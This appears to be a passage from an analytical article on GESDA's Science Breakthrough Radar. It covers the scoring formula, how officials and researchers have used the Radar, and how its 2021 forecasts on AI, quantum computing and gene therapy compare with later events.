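The Anticipation Potential had started to change before 2026. The fifth edition defines it by uncertainty, transformative effect and the opportunity for countries to act together. This definition leaves out public awareness, which had its own question in 2022. GESDA had already used the same definition for the 2024 edition, so the 2022 formula was probably out of use by then. In October 2025 GESDA added that the scores help to show where researchers feel "an urgency to anticipate" change.

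The method now has a full formula again. GESDA credits Edouard Machery, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, with helping to develop it. Before answering the survey, each respondent reads about the topic's four sub-fields and the advances the workshop expects in each. This gives everyone the same starting point, but it means the survey can't serve as an independent check on the workshop.

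The questions fall into four groups:

- **Impact on research:** whether the advances could produce methods or findings that other disciplines can use, change the field's basic concepts, open up new areas of research, or bring separate phenomena under one explanation.
- **Wider impact:** whether they could alter human nature and identity, the way people organise and live together, or their relationship with the planet.
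- **Timespan:** when major advances will arrive, on a scale that runs from "now" through 5, 10 and 25 years to "beyond 25 years".
- **Openness:** whether research could still go in several directions, whether its theories remain unsettled, and whether its methods and instruments still have room to grow.

GESDA averages the answers within each group and then combines the groups in pairs:

Significance = (impact on research + wider impact) ÷ 2

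Scope for action = (timespan + openness) ÷ 2

Anticipation Potential = (significance + scope for action) ÷ 2

It does this for each sub-field and averages the four results to get the topic's score. As in 2022, the score equals the average of four numbers, each worth 25%. Timespan has only one question, so that question counts as much as the three on openness together, and four times as much as any one question on research impact.

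Take an invented sub-field with a research impact of 7, a wider impact of 6, a timespan of 4 and an openness of 6. GESDA doesn't give the numerical scale, so the example uses the 1 to 10 of the old formula. In the second column researchers expect the same advances much later:

| | Nearer | More distant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact on research | 7 | 7 |
| Wider impact | 6 | 6 |
| *Significance* | *6.5* | *6.5* |
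| Timespan | 4 | 9 |
| Openness | 6 | 6 |
| *Scope for action* | *5* | *7.5* |
| **Anticipation Potential** | **5.75** | **7.0** |

Delaying the advances by five points adds 1.25 to the score, whereas the 2022 formula subtracted 1.25 for the same delay.

GESDA explains that urgency rises as a breakthrough comes closer, while the room to influence it shrinks, so a single score cannot track both. It chose to measure the room to influence. This suits a score meant to counter short-term thinking better than the 2022 rule did, and it fits GESDA's earlier advice to pay more attention to quantum biology.

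The name "scope for action" overstates what the questions measure. They cover whether the science is still open, but not whether a government could do anything about it by treaty, funding or regulation. The October 2025 definition did include the opportunity for countries to act together. Leaving this out of the questions could be defended, since a marine biologist is probably a better judge of whether marine biology is unsettled than of what diplomats can achieve. But the score then measures how unsettled and distant a field is, and GESDA infers the link to action. A field in which the big advance stays 25 years away for decades would keep its high timespan score throughout. The top of the scale is also odd, because "beyond 25 years" lies outside the period that the Radar covers.

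Effects on the wider world also count for less than before. In 2022, impact on people, society and the planet made up 25% of the score, and questions about how widely results would spread and how disruptive they would be added nearly 17%. Now wider impact is worth 25% in total, the same as impact on research. GESDA argues that researchers are best placed to judge research and that the Radar is about science. For diplomats, the change has a drawback as well as benefits, because a theory that unifies two branches of mathematics could earn as many points as a technology that changes how people live.

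GESDA presents the new score as comparable from year to year, but this can only be true from the first survey that used the new questions. If a topic's score rose between 2022 and 2026, the topic may have become more important, or researchers' views may not have changed and the score rose because the new formula gives a higher score for a longer wait.

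## How the Radar has been used and judged, and what became of its early forecasts

GESDA is the Radar's most visible user. Its *Summit 2021* (2021) describes the first edition as the starting point for every discussion at that year's summit, which more than 900 people attended in person or online. This somewhat overstates the Radar's role, since the agenda and the Radar were largely developed in parallel. By 2025 the summit had about 40 sessions and 90 speakers, Heilprin reported. Scientists gave briefings based on the Radar's three horizons, and closed-door workshops covered quantum technologies, space diplomacy and eco-augmentation.

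### A quantum institute

The Open Quantum Institute is the clearest case of a GESDA idea becoming an organisation. GESDA called it its "most mature solution idea" in *2023 highlights deep dives* (2023) and included the plan in that year's Radar. The institute aims to give people everywhere cloud access to a pool of public and private quantum computers, train people to use them, and offer a neutral forum on how to govern quantum computing. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, hosts it, and the bank UBS supports it. According to GESDA's *Quantum For All Progress Report 2024* (2024), the institute had signed 18 agreements with other institutions and taken on three new staff, while GESDA still led its diplomatic work.

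The Radar's part in this is harder to establish. GESDA's most mature project is in a field that GESDA, on its early page of key results, considered fairly well covered. A reasonable defence is that a company or a rich government can write a thorough quantum roadmap without planning for anyone else's access, but this is an argument about fairness, which GESDA could have made without a 25-year forecast.

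GESDA also has a stake in quantum computing. It is the presenting sponsor of XPRIZE Quantum Applications, a competition for useful quantum algorithms. GESDA's *Near-term applications of quantum computing* discloses the sponsorship and mentions the competition as a possible spur to progress. GESDA deserves credit for the disclosure, but an organisation that forecasts a technology and also runs projects on it has some reason to hope the forecast comes true.

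### Officials and researchers

Swiss and UN officials have attended GESDA's events and spoken well of anticipation. At the 2025 summit Alexandre Fasel, state secretary at the Swiss foreign ministry, said he had cleared the rest of the week's agenda "to learn what is in the new Radar". Cassis, the foreign minister, noted in his closing speech that in 2024, under the Swiss presidency, the UN Security Council had for the first time recognised a link between scientific progress and peace. Heilprin calls this a political win but doesn't connect it to the Radar.

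GESDA briefed the UN's Geneva office on the Radar in February 2022. The office's head, Tatiana Valovaya, told the 2025 summit that the world lacks international law for fast-moving areas such as gene editing and outer space. Ayaka Suzuki's talk to the review committee also covered the strategic value of anticipation for diplomacy, GESDA (2025) reported. This is evidence that officials take an interest, but not that a brief led to a change in any treaty, budget or regulation.

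Researchers have also used the Radar, but the best-documented case is a report that GESDA published as part of it, so it doesn't show that outside researchers rely on the forecasts. According to TUM, Sabina Leonelli and Richard Williams spent about a year writing the report, which covers the future of research and appeared in the fifth edition. In GESDA's *Science Lens*, they say they reviewed the literature widely, observed researchers closely at work, ran surveys on openness, data management and AI, and collaborated with scientific groups and policy organisations. This is a broader base of evidence than a workshop of a few hours.

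### Praise and criticism

Much of the praise comes from people with ties to GESDA. Daren Tang, head of the World Intellectual Property Organization and a member of GESDA's Diplomacy Forum, called GESDA "a classic example of how Geneva is playing to its strengths" in a session at the first summit, recorded in GESDA's *Co-Developing Accessible Advanced AI* (2021). The bioethicist Effy Vayena, who welcomed the initiative in a session on genetics, belonged to its Academic Forum. Wendell Wallach of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, and the publisher Jane Metcalfe were listed without such ties. Wallach wanted GESDA to help convene experts quickly when a new technology caused alarm, and Metcalfe wanted it to bring everyone involved in gene editing into one room. Both were commenting on GESDA's value as a host, not on the quality of its forecasts.

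Swissinfo asked experts at a GESDA event in Zurich the Radar's question about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The article, as republished by The Albertine Journal, reports which technologies they considered most important and describes the Radar as a summary of the main trends. Swissinfo adopted GESDA's framing without testing it. GESDA has also publicised the Radar in its own words in a supplement from NZZ Content Solutions, a sister business of the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*.

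Some of the more useful criticism came from insiders. Marie-Laure Salles, who sat on the first Radar's advisory board, said at the launch that "valleys of translation" lie between a breakthrough and any public benefit. She meant problems of trust, governance and ethics, which she said social scientists understand better than physicists do, and she wanted the two groups to work together from the start of the research. At the time of the third edition, GESDA answered by limiting its claim, writing that in its forecasts it did not aim "at this stage" to discuss what the advances meant for society or to take sides on whether they were desirable. The Sense-Making Labs of 2026 are a better answer, although they start only once the forecasts exist.

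According to TUM, Leonelli criticised the research system as a whole at the 2025 summit, arguing that private funding lets companies largely set the scientific agenda. This matters for the Radar because workshops of leading researchers will tend to forecast work that is already funded. Aebischer had said in 2021 that some top AI researchers had moved to large companies, and that GESDA had brought these actors into the Radar. Their involvement gives the Radar better information about industry, but doesn't address Leonelli's concern about who chooses the research questions.

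The most formal judgement of the Radar is the High-Level Review. GESDA confirms that the committee met in February 2026 and that the review produced recommendations, but its page about the review does not list them. None of this is an independent check of the forecasts, so the best evidence of their quality is what has happened since 2021.

### Artificial intelligence five years on

In early 2021 GESDA co-organised a session at a conference at EPFL, the Applied Machine Learning Days, and previewed the AI forecasts that it was preparing for the first Radar. It expected the following:

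- **Within 5 years (by 2026):** deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, would keep advancing and benefit more and more specialised applications.
- **In 10 to 25 years (2031 to 2046):** a "third wave" of AI would add context, common sense and higher-order reasoning. Machines would learn from much smaller datasets and manage "basic forms of reasoning".
- **After that:** artificial general intelligence might follow, but researchers disagreed about whether it would arrive within 25 years.

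The first expectation was right about the method. Rüdiger Urbanke, an EPFL computer scientist in GESDA's Academic Forum, made a similar prediction that October, expecting another five or ten years of exploiting neural networks and big data in which "amazing things will happen". GESDA was less accurate about the form the technology would take, as it had written about specialised applications, but the systems that changed public life were general ones. By about 2023, it was describing chatbots, image generators and coding assistants as commercial products that companies had already built into search engines and office software.

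The second forecast was badly off. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is far beyond basic reasoning, and it came about five years before the start of GESDA's range, 2031.

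GESDA's forecasts of timing were inconsistent even within 2021. In the abstract for its October session on AI, it wrote that "we are about to enter" the third wave, which turned out to be more accurate than the preview's estimate of 10 to 25 years.

A stricter comparison runs into another problem, because GESDA keeps replacing the things it forecasts. These are the four sub-fields of its AI topic at three dates:

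| First edition, 2021 | About 2023 | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deeper machine learning | Deeper machine learning | Future of generative AI |
| Human-centred AI | Multimodal AI | World-modelling and embodied AI |
| Next-level AI | Intelligent devices | AI for science |
| Interdisciplinary AI | Alternative AI | AI foundations |

Only one heading remained after the first two years, and none remains in the later version, GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence*. Updating the topic was sensible, since a brief that ignored chatbots would have been useless in 2023, but it removed most of the 2021 forecasts from the Radar before their first horizon arrived.

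### Quantum computing and gene therapy

GESDA did better on quantum computing. On its *Advanced AI* page, which also covers other computing topics, it expected more companies to sell quantum computers within five years, but expected the machines to be "solving only demonstration problems that are of no practical use". Both predictions look about right. McKinsey estimated that quantum computing companies had revenue of $650–750 million in 2024 and expected more than $1 billion for 2025, but the machines remain too small for most of the uses people hope for.

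The due date of this forecast is less clear. It uses the number of quantum algorithms known in 2020 as its baseline, so the text probably dates from the first edition and its five years ended in 2026. But the AI forecasts on the same page date from about 2023. If GESDA carried the quantum text over unchanged, republishing it restarted the five years, which will end in 2028.

GESDA gave a range of 5 to 10 years for gene therapy, or 2026 to 2031 counting from 2021. In *Negotiating the Boundaries of our Genetic Future* (2021), it expected therapies for "the most intractable inherited diseases and cancers" to go mainstream over the next decade.

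The forecast is on course, with five years left. Regulators have approved gene editing for some cancers, eye diseases and blood diseases, according to GESDA's *Cell and Gene Engineering*. The therapies aren't mainstream, and GESDA describes the move from rare and difficult diseases to more common ones as the next step.

Whether the forecast comes true depends on what "mainstream" means, and for whom. At the 2021 session, the geneticist Ambroise Wonkam pointed out that 300,000 children a year are born with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, 80% of them in Africa. George Church, a pioneer of gene editing, replied that cost matters as well as the number of people affected, since genetic drugs for rare diseases are very expensive and vaccines are cheap. A therapy could be routine in Geneva by 2031 but unavailable to most of the children Wonkam described. GESDA raised fair access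 in the session's abstract but didn't include it in the forecast.

### Mathematics, thirteen months later

GESDA had more recent evidence for the fifth edition, in October 2025. It wrote in the executive summary that AI tools "that assist mathematicians in their work" would probably help supply mathematics the world still lacks, such as better models of how oceans, climate and people interact. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came thirteen months later. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

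GESDA got the direction right but understated the size of the change. "Assist" is too weak a word for Claude's role. Alpöge steered the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The change was also quick. GESDA's *Deeper machine learning*, from about 2023, called AI "much less impressive" at mathematics and logic, and suggested that better reasoning might need new methods. That was a fair description of AI in 2023, but it was obsolete within three years.

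GESDA also wrote in 2025 that AI systems exploit correlations in data and have no common-sense grasp of cause and effect. This claim is harder to test with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about numbers and doesn't involve cause and effect. A system could prove the hypothesis and still misjudge why a patient got ill, so the proof is little evidence either way.

It does bear on two related warnings, that AI can produce plausible explanations with no basis in reality and that it can waste effort on paths a human scientist would dismiss. In mathematics, a proof checker largely removes the first problem because it rejects plausible but wrong steps. The warning may hold up better in climate science and ecology, where GESDA hoped for new mathematics, because those fields have no such checker for whether a model matches the world.

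### Can the forecasts be scored?

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts given as probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80% to an event that then happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while someone who gave it 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Averaging the scores over many questions shows who forecasts well.

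The Radar's briefs contain no probabilities to put into this formula. The 2021 AI preview included two, a 10% chance of general AI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, but GESDA took them from a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

The forecasts don't come with probabilities, but some of those on GESDA's page about AI and quantum technologies are specific enough for a reader to check whether they came true. These include secure quantum links over more than 500 kilometres, computers with millions of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), and the expectation, from about 2023, that most countries would regulate AI within five years.

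Other forecasts are much harder to check. For the five-year horizon of "alternative AI", meaning approaches other than deep learning, GESDA wrote that these approaches will become backwaters if deep learning keeps improving with scale, and that the best systems will combine many methods if it hits a barrier. One of the two was nearly bound to happen. In quantum sensing, GESDA listed earthquake monitoring and the detection of nuclear tests at both the five-year and ten-year horizons, with the sensors forming a network in the later entry. If such sensors arrive in seven years, a generous reader could count either entry as correct. A single entry can also contain half a dozen separate claims, so the "216 breakthroughs" are not 216 individual predictions that can each be marked right or wrong.

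GESDA replies, as it did at the launch, that it never meant to predict, and the third edition called the trends "not absolute predictions". GESDA's main page about the Radar still advertises predictions, but the reply has some merit. A scenario can be worth discussing even if it's unlikely, and it shouldn't be marked down just because it didn't happen.

The problem with the forecasts is their dates. GESDA sorts them by 5, 10 and 25 years because diplomats need to know how long they have. The fifth edition gave an example of why this matters. Researchers began talking to regulators a quarter of a century ago about babies with DNA from three people, a way to avoid certain inherited diseases, and the first babies GESDA had in mind were born in 2025. That effort began long before GESDA existed, but it shows what early warning can achieve. If the babies had been born after only five years, the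 regulators would probably not have been ready, even if the scenario itself was sound.

GESDA already has material for a fairer test. It surveys researchers about when they expect major advances, and dates are easier to prove wrong than scenarios. If GESDA published the spread of answers for each sub-field and stated plainly what would count as the advance, anyone could check the answers in 2031.
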